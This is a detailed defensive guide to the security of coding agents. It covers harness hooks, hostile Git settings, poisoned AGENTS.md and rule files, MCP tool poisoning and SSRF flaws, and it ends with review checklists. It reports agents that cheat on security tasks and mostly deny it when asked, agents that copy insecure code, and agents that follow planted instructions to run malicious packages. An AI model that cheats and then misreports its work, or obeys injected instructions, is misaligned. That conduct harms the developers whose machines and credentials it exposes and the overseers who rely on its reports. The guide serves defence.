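Telling agents not to cheat helps, but it isn't enough to stop them. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 offensive security tasks. Explicit prohibitions and warnings cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but under the strictest prompt, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Cheating increased for four models. Rates may differ in ordinary coding, because security tasks reward finding a way around obstacles.

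Asking the agent afterwards isn't a reliable check either. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all five frontier models it tested on cyber tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. Reviewers should look at the record of actions instead.

There is also some evidence from everyday use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, including 622 of destructive actions and 49 of misused credentials. Nobody has verified the reports, and a language model sorted them into categories. They show what kinds of harm users report but not how often harm occurs, because nobody counted the sessions without problems.

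### Insecure code

An agent can weaken a project's security while doing exactly what the developer asked. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara et al., November 2026) tested whether agents copy security flaws from existing code.

Their first experiment had 96 tasks, each requiring an agent to write a new backend application (the part of a web service that runs on a server). The project folder contained other applications that the new one didn't need. The researchers ran the tasks with secure versions of these other applications, with insecure versions, and with none. An agent's work passed only if it functioned correctly and withstood a set of known attacks.

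Insecure neighbours lowered the share of passing applications by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with no neighbours. The drop ranged from 2.1 points for Claude Opus 5 to 4.5 for GLM 5.3. Secure neighbours raised the share by an average of 4.4 points, so the gap between secure and insecure neighbours was 7.8 points.

The effect was much larger in the second experiment, which used real projects in C and C++. The researchers removed code that had once contained a memory-safety flaw and asked agents to write it again. Similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one version and insecure in the other. Across five models, the share of secure results was on average 35.4 percentage points lower in the insecure version. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91.0% to 42.0%.

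The 35.4-point gap is between secure and insecure surroundings, so the comparable gap in the backend experiment is 7.8 points, not 3.4. The 35.4-point figure comes from only 20 pairs of tasks, which the researchers chose because the projects contained similar code to copy, so it isn't an estimate of how often agents write insecure C or C++ in general.

Asking agents to follow the project's existing style widened the C and C++ gap for all five models, to between 39 and 55 points. Many teams put that request in an instruction file without thinking of it as a security decision. Warning agents not to bring in bugs from existing code, or reminding them to follow good security practice, narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

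The agents often had the knowledge to avoid the flaw. When Sun and colleagues asked three of the models to review their own vulnerable code, the models identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. Without that request, they rarely mentioned it. Claude Opus 5.5 raised the concern in 11.8% of its final messages about vulnerable code, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A separate review step after the code is written is therefore an easy improvement, though it would still miss many flaws. Fixing known flaws before giving an agent related work removes the bad examples.

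### Better training or protection outside the model

People disagree about whether better training can make models safe enough or whether protection has to come from outside the model, for example from a program that blocks network connections regardless of the model's output.

One argument for training is that it has produced large measured improvements. Maloyan and Namiot cite SecAlign, a training method that cut the success rate of injection attacks from 96% to 2% in published tests. GPT-6 Sol's score also suggests that a current model resists most of the indirect attacks in its maker's test. Another argument is that training can improve judgement where no simple rule separates good actions from bad ones.

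The main objection is that an attacker doesn't choose attacks at random from a test set. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get around a model's rules). Their success rates were above 90% against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for most of them.

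Maloyan and Namiot use that result to argue for protection in the design of the whole system, but their January 2026 survey overstates it. They write that attack success rates exceeded 90% against all 12 defences, while their table lists six with rates from 78% to 93%. They count 42 attack techniques and 18 defences in the abstract but 31 and 12 in the list of contributions. They also give a figure for "tested platforms" after stating that they ran no replication experiments. The original studies are a better source for these numbers.

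Protection outside the model also has drawbacks. According to Maloyan and Namiot, CaMeL, a system that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data, could complete 77% of the tasks in one benchmark with provable security. Rules that forbid whole types of action can also block legitimate work, as Fu and colleagues found when they put such rules in the prompt. With only a general warning about unsafe output, 66.0% of attacks on GPT-5.4-mini and 94.7% of those on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded. A detailed list of restrictions cut these rates to 11.3% and 6.0%, but the models then completed only 20.7% and 60.7% of legitimate tasks that used similar operations. A program that enforced the same list would also block legitimate work, unless it could track where each request came from.

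The argument for protection outside the model is stronger for prompt injection and hidden behaviour than for insecure code. Training can make failures rarer, but an attacker can search for the ones that remain, and no test can show that a hidden rule is absent. A limit on what the agent can reach still works when the model fails. Against insecure code, better training and careful code review do more than restricting access, because the agent needs permission to edit the project and a flawed edit uses the same permission as a good one.

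## Assessing project files, settings and hooks

In the booking website's inventory, colleagues control the instruction and settings files, but in a downloaded project a stranger controls both. If a payment company sends the developer a sample application as a zip archive, and the developer unpacks it, starts the harness in the new folder and accepts the trust prompt, the project may run code on the machine before the developer types a request.

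### What happens when a project opens

The details vary between harnesses and versions, but the usual order is as follows.

The harness often begins by running Git, the version-control program, to check which branch the project is on and which files have changed. Git reads settings from the project's hidden .git folder, and some of those settings name a program for Git to run. A harness can avoid running an untrusted program by waiting for the developer to decide whether to trust the project, or by ignoring such settings, but several harnesses did neither.

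According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code shows its trust dialog in interactive sessions, and project-defined MCP servers have their own approval prompt, which some kinds of session skip. A reviewer should therefore check separately what happens in unattended runs.

Once the developer accepts, the harness applies the project's settings. It may start local MCP servers, run hooks set for the start of a session and set environment variables, which are named values that programs read when they run. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) showed that a trusted project could run its own code at this point in both Codex and Claude Code, without a reply from the model or a request to approve a command. In Codex, the code was a local MCP server, while in Claude Code, the project's settings changed where the harness looked for Git, so a routine background check ran a program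 from the project instead.

The model receives the instruction file's text with the first request. It receives the README and the code later, and only if the agent reads them.

| Project file | What acts on it | When it can first take effect | Can the model refuse? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Git settings | Git, when the harness calls it | Before the trust question in some versions | No |
| Environment variables in the settings file | The harness and the programs it starts | After trust | No |
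| Local MCP server definition | The harness, which starts the server | After trust, sometimes with a second approval | No, though it can decline to use the tools |
| Hook | The harness | At the start of the session | No |
| Instruction file | The model | With the first request | Yes, but not reliably |
| README, code and comments | The model | When the agent reads them | Yes, but not reliably |

### Why a model can't refuse a hook

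If a hook is tied to the start of a session, the harness runs its command before the model has received anything, so the model cannot intervene. If a hook is tied to the developer submitting a request, the command runs before the model reads the request, even if the model then declines it.

A hook tied to tool calls runs only when the model requests a tool, but any harmless request can trigger it, such as one to display the README. The model usually isn't told that the hook exists.

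Codex has added controls over hooks in stages, according to Datadog Security Labs. Version 0.122.0 stopped loading hooks from untrusted projects. Version 0.129.0 began hashing each command hook's definition and skipping the hook until the user had reviewed it, and version 0.131.0 added a full review screen at startup. Hooks that an organisation manages centrally are exempt. A new or altered definition needs a review, but the hash doesn't cover the scripts that the definition points to, so changing only a script doesn't trigger another one.

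Claude Code has no equivalent step for hooks. In both products, a project can also run code without a hook, as with the MCP server and the redirected Git check. A clean project folder doesn't rule out hostile hooks, because plugin updates and malware can add them elsewhere.

### Check Point's findings on Claude Code

*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three flaws that the security company Check Point found in how Claude Code handles project files.

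The first involved a hook in a project's settings file. Claude Code showed its trust dialog before running the hook, but the dialog's wording about executing files "with your permission" led the researchers to expect another request before anything ran. Claude Code ran the hook without one. They reported this on 21 July 2025, and Anthropic completed a fix on 26 August. The fix made the warning clearer, but hooks in a trusted project still ran without further approval.

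The second flaw got around that warning. A project could define MCP servers and approve them in advance in its own settings file, so a server's startup command ran before the developer could read the dialog. Check Point reported the problem on 3 September 2025. By 22 September, Anthropic had changed Claude Code to hold back all such servers until the user approved them.

The third flaw exposed the developer's API key, which identifies a customer to Anthropic. A project's settings could change where Claude Code sent its requests, and it sent the first ones, with the key attached, before the developer had answered the trust prompt. Check Point reported the flaw on 28 October, and Anthropic fixed it on 28 December. Claude Code now sends nothing until the developer accepts the prompt.

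ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution* lists severity scores of 8.7 out of 10 for the first two flaws and 5.3 for the third. The higher scores for the first two are defensible because an attacker who can run code on a laptop can often also steal the key that the third flaw exposes. A team might still rank the third higher, because Donenfeld and Vanunu found that a stolen key gave access to files that colleagues had stored in the same online workspace, which could spread the damage beyond one laptop.

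Anthropic had fixed all three before Check Point published its findings in February 2026. The trust check soon failed in another way. According to Rapid7, Claude Code versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83 could mistake a malicious project for a folder the developer had already trusted, skip the dialog and run the project's hooks immediately. The attacker had to know or guess the path of a trusted folder. Version 2.1.84 fixed this.

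### Git settings in seven agents

On 1 September 2026, Manifold Security disclosed eight flaws in seven command-line agents, under the name GitSpawn. They all arose when an agent ran Git in the background without neutralising the project's Git settings. One such setting, meant to improve performance, holds a command that Git runs when it checks for changed files. The command ran with the developer's rights, outside the agent's sandbox and without an approval prompt.

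An ordinary clone doesn't copy these settings. They arrive only if the project comes with its .git folder intact, for example in a shared archive, in a synchronised folder or on a USB stick. The payment company's zip file could therefore contain them.

The table combines the versions in The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) with the vendors' replies listed in paddo's *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (2026).

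| Agent | Affected versions | Status on 1 September | Vendor's response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, at startup | Confirmed in 2.1.193 | Fixed by 2.1.196 | Closed the report as a duplicate |
| Claude Code, cloud review command | Confirmed in 2.1.252 | Not fixed | Closed the report as a duplicate of an internal ticket |
| Codex CLI | 0.102.0 to 0.130.0 | Fixed in 0.131.0 | Published three vulnerability records |
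| Cursor | Not listed | Fixed | Closed the report as a duplicate |
| goose | All before 1.44.0 | Fixed in 1.44.0 | Published an advisory |
| Grok Build | Confirmed in 0.2.93 and 1.0.13 | Not fixed | Closed the report as a duplicate of one it had called "informative" |
| Hermes Agent | Confirmed in 0.18.2 and 0.21.0 | Not fixed | No assessment after six contacts |
| Qwen Code | Confirmed in 0.19.6 and 0.22.3 | Not fixed | Accepted the report |

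Three days after the disclosure, paddo tested Claude Code 2.1.259 and found the startup flaw closed, at least in non-interactive mode, but didn't test the cloud review command. A reviewer should assume that each of the four unfixed flaws remains until the vendor confirms a fix. The September result for Grok Build may not apply to SpaceX's current terminal tool. In September, the name belonged to xAI's own terminal agent, and SpaceX's tool has since moved to Cursor's harness.

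Five of Manifold's eight reports were duplicates, which means other people were finding the same vulnerabilities. The problem was also known by 2021, when Visual Studio Code fixed it by blocking Git operations until the user trusted the folder.

Claude Code's history suggests why the problem keeps returning. Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* describes an earlier form of the flaw, which Anthropic mitigated in version 2.0.34 by moving a Git check to after the trust dialog. Manifold found that the startup behaviour had returned by version 2.1.193. Anthropic then removed the dangerous setting from the Git calls made at startup. Manifold found that the cloud review command, which makes its own Git calls, missed a different setting.

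Removing settings on each Git call is fragile, because every new feature that uses Git needs the same treatment. Unlike Visual Studio Code's method, however, it also protects a developer who has already trusted the folder. A harness can use both methods. Git's own 2022 protection does not replace either. When the security company grith tested that protection against a project delivered with hostile settings, the command still ran, whereas blanking the setting blocked it.

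### Poisoned instruction files

An attacker who can't get the harness or Git to run a command can still try to get the model to run it. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran an early large test of this in *Your AI, My Shell*, using a program they called AIShellJack. They wrote 314 malicious instructions and planted them in coding rule files, which developers often download to give an agent a set of conventions. They then asked Cursor and GitHub Copilot to do ordinary refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

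The attack success rate ranged from 41.1% for Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 84.1% for Cursor with automatic model selection. The harness made a large difference. With Claude 4 Sonnet on the same project, attacks succeeded 69.1% of the time in Cursor and 52.2% in Copilot.

These results are from 2025, and vendors have since replaced the products and models tested. The conditions favoured the attacker because both editors ran commands without requiring approval. The researchers ran each test once. An attack could count as successful if the agent ran only part of the intended command, although a manual check found that 89.6% of the counted successes were complete.

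In a smaller test with 20 instructions, changing the developer's request made little difference, but two less insistent versions of the planted text succeeded 0 and 1 times out of 20. A tester who had tried only those versions would have concluded that Cursor was safe.

*AIShellJack*'s creators returned to the subject in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026), where they call the weakness "a fundamental architectural flaw" rather than a bug in one application. Later work with newer products supports them to the extent that the attacks still succeed:

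- *IssueTrojanBench* (2026) covers 4,176 runs with Codex, Cursor and Claude Code and reports a 79% attack success rate. The attacks arrived in the text of issues, and some asked the agent to weaken the rules in the project's instruction files. A successful edit of that kind could affect later sessions too. The 79% includes other kinds of attack, so it isn't a rate for instruction files alone.
- Waizman (2026), in *OpenAI Codex injection in AGENTS.md*, found that Codex in its non-interactive mode carried out planted instructions from a project's AGENTS.md before starting on the user's request.
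- NVIDIA's AI Red Team used a malicious dependency to steer Codex through AGENTS.md. An attacker in that position can already run code, as NVIDIA acknowledges, so the extra danger is influence over what the agent writes.
- The AI Now Institute built an attack that got agents using models as recent as Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to run unauthorized code while they were looking for vulnerabilities.

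### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

In October 2026, the company Forever Security reported an instruction-file attack on a customer's machine. The company's product had stopped a coding agent from installing a known malicious package. According to its *Markdown Is the New Executable*, the agent was following an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, where it had started its session. Nobody knew how the file got there.

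The Downloads folder is unusual because a website can save a file there without a click and choose its name and contents. Operating systems' protections against downloaded programs don't apply to text files. The file does nothing until someone starts an agent in the folder. In this case, the file contained instructions for the agent to change its own configuration, which could lead to malware or the theft of a login token.

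Forever Security ran the original file with Codex in an isolated virtual machine, and Codex fetched and ran the malicious package. Forever Security also reproduced the attack on Claude Code. Claude Code has been able to read AGENTS.md files since September, according to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026), so an attacker can reach both products with the same filename.

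The tests show that a website could deliver such a file, but not that one did so here. The figures on exposure are weaker. Forever Security first reports that half of the companies it measured had employees using these assistants, then that about half of its customers run a coding agent inside the Downloads folder, which is a different and much more alarming claim. Both figures count companies rather than developers, and the companies are customers of Forever Security, which sells monitoring for AI agents.

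There is no fixed version to install. Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the AGENTS.md in its folder is working as designed. This is a little too generous to the vendors, since a harness could refuse to load instruction files from Downloads or ask again when a new one appears. Until then, *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) offers the simplest protection, which is never to start an agent in Downloads or any other folder the developer doesn't control.

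### What a developer agrees to by trusting a project

Letting a project run code before the developer is asked to trust it is hard to justify, and Anthropic fixed the cases that Check Point reported. But vendors don't always call this a security problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* describes another Manifold finding, in which a cloned project could run commands in Cursor's command-line agent before the developer had decided to trust it. Cursor fixed this within three days, then closed the report as "informative", meaning that it saw no security impact, and published no advisory. A company that relies on advisories to decide when to update would have missed the fix.

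Harm is harder to assess when it follows consent. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* (May 2026) describes how a Claude Code project could use three of its own settings to start programs once the developer had accepted the dialog. Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model, the set of attacks it tries to prevent. In its view, a person who accepts the dialog consents to the project's whole configuration.

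A good argument for that position is that developers want a project's settings to take effect, and running the project's tests executes its code anyway. A dialog that listed every setting would also be long and still wouldn't show what each script does.

Adversa AI objects that the dialog in version 2.1 and later doesn't tell people what they are accepting, though it doesn't dispute where Anthropic draws the line. It calls the change a regression because an earlier dialog mentioned code execution. Anthropic had responded to Check Point's first finding with that kind of warning. If the hook is acceptable because users consent to it, removing the explanation undoes much of the fix.

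Another difficulty, as Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* points out, is that trust persists after one approval, even though the next update can change the files. The Downloads case is an extreme example, because Claude Code saves trust for each folder and a website can add files later. Codex's review of changed hooks addresses part of this problem.

Clearer wording in the trust dialog wouldn't protect everyone. In the Contagious Interview campaign described by Microsoft, fake recruiters persuaded developers to clone and trust malicious projects, and Visual Studio Code then ran a task from the project. Someone who believes that a job depends on opening the project may accept even a frank warning. Still, the researchers are right about the dialog. The vendor could easily add a sentence saying that the project may run code immediately, and without it the developer's approval can hardly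 be called consent. In the meantime, Datadog Security Labs recommends treating the decision to trust a project like a decision to run its setup script.

### Checklist for an unfamiliar project

A reviewer can't prove that a project is safe by reading it, because an attacker needs only one hiding place. These checks can still find many of the problems described above, and the reviewer should do them before anyone accepts the trust dialog.

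1. **Keep the harness closed.** Inspect the files in a plain text viewer. Some editors run Git when they open a folder, and so do command prompts that display the current branch.
2. **Check how the project arrived.** If it came as an archive or through a shared folder, get a fresh clone from a source you have verified. If there isn't one, inspect the settings in the .git folder and look for any that name a program.
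3. **Update the harness.** For the startup Git flaws, the minimum versions are 2.1.196 for Claude Code, 0.131.0 for Codex CLI and 1.44.0 for goose. Later versions are preferable because they may contain other fixes.
4. **Look through every tool's configuration.** This includes .claude, .codex, .gemini, .vscode, .devcontainer and .mcp.json, even if you don't use the tool at present. Note each hook, MCP server, editor task and environment variable, and anything that grants an approval in advance.
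5. **Follow the references.** When a setting names a script or program, read that file too. A familiar program name isn't enough, because the project may supply its own version.
6. **Read the instruction files and skills in full.** Stop if they tell the agent to install something unrelated to the project, send data elsewhere, change its own configuration or hide an action from the user.
7. **Choose where to open it.** Give the project its own folder, away from Downloads. If you can't account for everything it would run, use a disposable environment that contains no sensitive credentials.
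8. **Record the exact commit you reviewed.** Before pulling a newer one, check what has changed in the configuration, the instruction files and the scripts they use, since the harness may not ask for trust again.

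## Assessing tool servers

Checking a project's settings can stop a harness from starting an MCP server that the developer never asked for. A developer who does want the server has to assess the server itself. The booking website's agent uses two MCP servers, a local documentation search and a remote issue tracker.

Tool servers are increasingly used to make changes as well as to look things up. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites Stein's analysis of 177,436 published tools, in which tools that change something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% of usage between November 2024 and February 2026.

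### From launch to result

A connection begins when the harness starts a local server or contacts a remote one. The documentation search runs locally as a separate process and exchanges messages with the harness through standard input and output (stdio). Such a process normally has all of the developer's file permissions, as Huang, Tang and colleagues explain in *My Credentials, Please* (2026). The issue tracker runs remotely on its operator's computers, so it can't open files on the developer's laptop, but it receives whatever the agent sends.

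The server may also need credentials. A local server takes them from its environment, for example from variables the harness sets at launch. A remote server can require a token, which an authorization server issues after the developer logs in through a browser. The harness then attaches the token to every request.

The harness then requests the server's list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description and a schema that defines the arguments it accepts. The model has to choose a tool from this text alone because it can't see the tool's code, as Shi, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026).

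If the developer asks how a library handles time zones, the model can request a documentation search. After the usual approval, the server runs the code and returns the result.

| Step | Who relies on whom | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Launch or connection | The developer relies on the publisher or remote operator | The code does more than the developer expects |
| Credentials | The developer relies on the server to protect and limit their use | The server leaks a token or uses it for something else |
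| Discovery | The model relies on the server's description of its own tools | The description is false or contains instructions |
| Approval | The developer relies on the server to do only what the call describes | The server also opens other files or contacts other systems |
| Call | The server relies on the agent to send arguments that the user would want | An attacker's text has influenced a file name or web address |
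| Result | The model relies on the server and on whoever wrote the returned content | The result contains a prompt injection |

Developers can easily overestimate how much protection the approval step gives. A dialog may show the tool's name and arguments, but accepting it doesn't limit which files a local server's process can open. Schneider notes in *Why MCP security is different* that the protocol also doesn't inherently give a server the identity of the user behind a request, so a server with broad rights may use them on behalf of the wrong person.

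### Malicious servers

The operator of a malicious tool server writes the tool descriptions that the model reads. In an attack called tool poisoning, a description contains instructions meant to steer the model. These instructions may have nothing to do with the tool, and the model can follow them without ever calling it.

A tool's description can also be false. Shi and colleagues found a tool that claimed to convert PDF files locally but uploaded them to an outside service. They don't accuse its developer of malice, but an attacker could create the same mismatch on purpose. A person reading the descriptions might notice a strange instruction to the model, but couldn't detect a plausible false claim without examining the code or watching what the tool does.

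The operator of a remote server can change a tool's description at any time, so even a careful review covers only the version the user read. An update to a local server at least gives the user a chance to inspect the change, though Schneider notes that few do.

One server's text can also affect how an agent uses another. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs in which an agent was connected to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious one. The malicious server's tool descriptions led the agent to expose WhatsApp messages without the user's knowledge or approval. To hide the attack, the malicious server provided a harmless description at installation and switched to a hostile one later.

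A review of the WhatsApp server alone would not have revealed this attack. Reviewers need to first identify which servers share a session, then trace how data could move between their tools. They should also look for duplicate tool names. The NSA warns that many harnesses can't specify a unique identifier for each tool, so a malicious tool with a familiar name could take the place of a legitimate one.

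### Honest servers with flaws

A legitimate server can be just as dangerous as a malicious one if an attacker can control what it does. The simplest flaw is missing authentication, where the server accepts requests from anyone who can reach it. Akamai, which sells web security, found vulnerabilities in MCP servers for the databases Apache Doris, Apache Pinot and Alibaba RDS. The flaws were missing authentication, data readable without logging in, and unsafe handling of database queries. The Pinot vulnerability received the maximum severity score of 10.0.

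Authentication offers little protection if the token grants too much access. The NSA describes how GitHub's MCP server could act on all of a user's repositories, private and public, so a compromised tool could read private content and publish it in a public one. The booking website's issue tracker has a similar token.

#### Excessive file access

Anthropic's Git server had two flaws of this kind. One tool could create a repository anywhere the developer had write permission, even outside the selected workspace. Yarden Porat reported the flaw, and version 2025.9.25 removed the tool. Another tool, which stages files for a commit, didn't check that they were inside the project until version 2026.1.14. In both cases, an attacker only had to influence a file or folder name in the agent's request, and the server then acted with the developer's permissions.

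#### Server-side request forgery

In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker influences the address that a server contacts. The server may be able to reach internal systems that the attacker can't.

In October 2026, Stanciuc reported in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate DINUM and the Indonesian city of Tangerang had fixed SSRF flaws in their MCP servers. The independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin had reported all five flaws.

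A flaw in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 and had a severity score of 8.0. The server didn't restrict redirects or check which network address it was about to contact. The fix added lists of allowed and blocked address ranges. It also guards against DNS rebinding, in which a domain name resolves to a safe address during the check and a different one afterwards.

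JPMorgan's server had two tools for fetching content. One checked each address against a list of approved domains, but the other fetched any address it received. JPMorgan had adapted the component from an Amazon Web Services project that never fetched an address supplied by the caller, so a review of the original would not have revealed the flaw.

A public advisory confirms Google's fix, while the accounts of the other four cases come from Mohiuddin. The five cases support his prediction, made in May, that teams with no code in common would keep making this mistake, but they can't show how common it is because he chose which servers to examine. In a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, Mohiuddin also cites other people's reports of SSRF in a server from MCP's repository and in Microsoft's browser-automation server.

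### Two large measurements

Larger studies also have trouble getting a representative sample. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) explains that most published servers can't simply be launched, so researchers who study running servers have to select or repair them. The largest such project, MCPZoo, collected 64,611 servers and made 37,288 of them testable.

#### File access

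In an October 2026 paper, Huang and colleagues studied whether MCP servers could reach files that their tools had no reason to use. Several of the paper's numbers are easy to confuse.

| Number | What it counts |
| --- | --- |
| 21,097 | Servers listed in nine registries |
| 7,222 | Local open-source servers that the researchers tried to start |
| 4,806 | Servers that they could start and classify |
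| 787 | Classified servers that showed signs of file access but didn't have a file-system label (16.4%) |
| 2,818 | Servers with possible flaws, out of 4,292 with results from a source-code scan (65.7%) |
| 150 | Combinations of tool and access policy in which live tests confirmed a flaw |

The 16.4% is not a vulnerability rate, because a server that stores an agent's memories, for example, may need to save files even though it is not a file tool. A language model assigned the labels, and the researchers had no independent labels to check them against.

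They did check two later classifiers by hand. The first flagged tools that could reach files beyond their stated purpose, with one false alarm and six misses among 300 tools. The second flagged file checks that an attacker could bypass, with seven false alarms and one miss among 297 findings. These error rates don't apply to the live tests.

For the live tests, the researchers inferred which files each tool needed and put a fake credential elsewhere. To confirm a flaw, they required the tool to disclose the credential when it ran normally, complete a legitimate request inside a sandbox, and fail to disclose the credential inside the same sandbox. In 136 of the 150 cases, they found the exact credential in the server's reply. The other 14 depended on different evidence, such as a changed file.

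The 150 cases are good evidence that the problem exists, but they don't show how common it is, because Huang and colleagues tested candidates that already looked suspicious. The researchers also didn't measure how accurately they had inferred the files each tool needed. Their conclusion that sandboxes reliably block this kind of access without disrupting legitimate work is too strong, because they only counted cases where the sandbox had done both.

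#### Descriptions that don't match the code

Shi and colleagues examined 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. Their program, DCIChecker, collected each tool's description and the relevant code, then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether the two agreed and, separately, whether they conflicted. If the answers contradicted each other, the program used a third prompt to decide between them.

DCIChecker found 1,907 inconsistent tools, or 9.93% of the total. Another 2,170 tools had no description to compare, and excluding them raises the rate to 11.2% of the remaining 17,030. The inconsistent tools were concentrated, with 8.27% of the servers accounting for 60.3% of them.

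The most common mismatch, at 35.4%, was a description that overstated what the code did. That can make an agent choose the wrong tool, but isn't always a security problem. Undeclared side effects, such as changing files or sending data elsewhere, made up 24.8%.

The researchers checked 400 results by hand. Of the 200 tools DCIChecker had flagged, 8 were flagged wrongly, and of the 200 it had passed, 5 had an inconsistency it missed. The researchers calculated from this that DCIChecker finds 97.46% of inconsistencies, but that figure applies only to a sample in which half of the tools were flagged. In the full set, about eight tools passed for every one flagged. At the same error rates, DCIChecker would have found about 83% of all inconsistencies and missed about 380. About 13% of tools with descriptions would then have an inconsistency. These estimates are rough because they depend on only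 five misses.

Other scanners are a poor substitute for this comparison. In a separate test with 280 artificial mismatches, DCIChecker detected 263, Snyk's Agent Scan 69 and MCP-Shield 8. Agent Scan and MCP-Shield look mainly for other security problems, so a clean result from either is weak evidence that the descriptions are true.

Both studies needed source code, so their results are more relevant to the local documentation search than to the issue tracker, whose code the developer can't examine.

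### The July 2026 revision

The protocol changed substantially on 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) says the update removed the opening handshake and protocol-managed sessions. Each request now carries the information needed to process it, so any copy of a server can answer. A server also can't send the harness unprompted requests. If it needs confirmation from the user, it returns a result that asks for more input, and the harness repeats the original call with the answer.

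The revision also deprecated Roots, a feature that lets a harness specify which folders a server should use. Roots will keep working for at least 12 months. The suggested replacements are tool arguments, resource addresses or the server's configuration. Configuration is the safest for setting a limit, because hostile text can influence a model's choice of arguments. In every case, something still has to enforce the limit.

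Authorization remains optional, according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). Local servers should take credentials from their environment instead of using the protocol's login process. If a remote server does use that process, several requirements apply:

- The server must check that each token was issued for its own use. It must not pass that token on to another service.
- The harness must name the server for which it wants a token. It must also use PKCE, a method that stops a thief from redeeming an intercepted login code.
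- If the login response identifies its issuer, the harness must check that this is the issuer it expected. It must not reuse credentials from one authorization server with another.

Model Context Protocol (2025) already required the harness to name the intended server in June 2025. The issuer check is new, and protects against a malicious authorization server that tries to obtain a code or token from an honest one.

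Server developers now have more responsibility for tracking work that spans several calls. The server can create an identifier, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. In the release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026) argues that this works better than hidden session data because the model can see the identifier and use it across tools.

Akamai researchers Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri warn in *The New MCP Specification* that an attacker could take over another user's work if identifiers are predictable or a server fails to check them. They acknowledge that the specification tells developers to verify this information, but object that it doesn't provide a standard method.

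Critics also warn that servers might trust unsigned metadata that a client can write. Requests now repeat some information from the body in their headers, which could contradict the body or expose secrets to logging systems. Interactive panels could display malicious content, and attackers could exhaust a server's resources by starting long tasks and disconnecting.

Akamai published this analysis in June, before the final release, and sells products for the problems it describes. Most of the criticisms are still reasonable. The final specification defines an error for headers that don't match the body, but this helps only if servers compare the two. Zavodchik and colleagues also credit the revision with removing protocol-level session hijacking and unsolicited server prompts. Their claim that it forces a move to strict login requirements goes too far, because a server can still omit authorization.

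The revision makes changes to tool descriptions a little easier to detect. A server's list of tools no longer varies by connection and should arrive in a consistent order, so a reviewer can compare copies saved on different dates. But the changelog doesn't list any requirement to ask the user for approval again when a description changes.

### The NSA's guidance

The NSA published its guidance in May 2026, so its concerns about protocol-managed sessions are partly out of date. Its main criticism, that the protocol leaves much of its security to server and harness developers, still applies. Many of them omit authentication or useful logs, or don't ask for approval again after a change.

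The NSA recommends choosing maintained projects, because many popular servers no longer receive updates. It also recommends sandboxing each tool, filtering outgoing connections, checking arguments, treating every result as untrusted, and logging each call with its arguments and the identities involved. Organisations should also scan their networks for unapproved MCP servers.

The NSA prefers local servers for private data because they reduce the risk of leaks to an outside operator. But a local server normally gets the developer's full file permissions, so running one without a sandbox could be riskier than using a remote server. The NSA also suggests adding cryptographic signatures to messages, but the protocol doesn't provide these, and a developer who connects someone else's server usually can't add them alone.

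### Is command execution a flaw in the protocol?

In 2026, OX Security argued that the way MCP starts local servers is a flaw in the protocol. The configuration for a local server names a program to run. OX found products in which an attacker's input could reach that configuration and make the product run a command. It reported more than ten serious vulnerabilities and said it had run commands on six live platforms.

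OX wants the official MCP software development kits to restrict which commands they can start, or to start only programs declared in a manifest. A change to the kits could protect many products, whereas now every developer has to avoid the same mistake.

Anthropic declined to change the protocol and called the behaviour "expected", according to Tom's Hardware. OX says Anthropic considers the launch method a secure default and holds developers responsible for cleaning the input. TechInformed quotes the specification's warning that MCP can create "arbitrary data access and code execution paths".

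Anthropic is right that a local server's configuration is meant to start a program. A list of approved commands would also give limited protection if it included general-purpose programs that can run other code. The vulnerability arises when someone who shouldn't choose the program can. Anthropic treated that as a fault in Claude Code when it stopped projects from approving their own servers.

OX still has a good argument for safer defaults, because when many teams make the same mistake with the same software development kits, telling each team to be more careful is unlikely to be enough. Its headline figure of 150 million downloads is less persuasive, because downloads don't show how many installations let an attacker reach the configuration. OX lists Cursor, Visual Studio Code, Windsurf, Claude Code and Gemini CLI as vulnerable, but found that only Windsurf could be exploited without user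 action.

Whoever is right about the protocol, a developer should treat adding a local server as installing a program.

### Questions before connecting a server

| Question | Evidence that answers it |
| --- | --- |
| Who publishes or operates the server, and do they maintain it? | A verified publisher, recent releases and a record of security fixes |
| What will the harness start or contact? | The full configuration entry, including the program or address it names |
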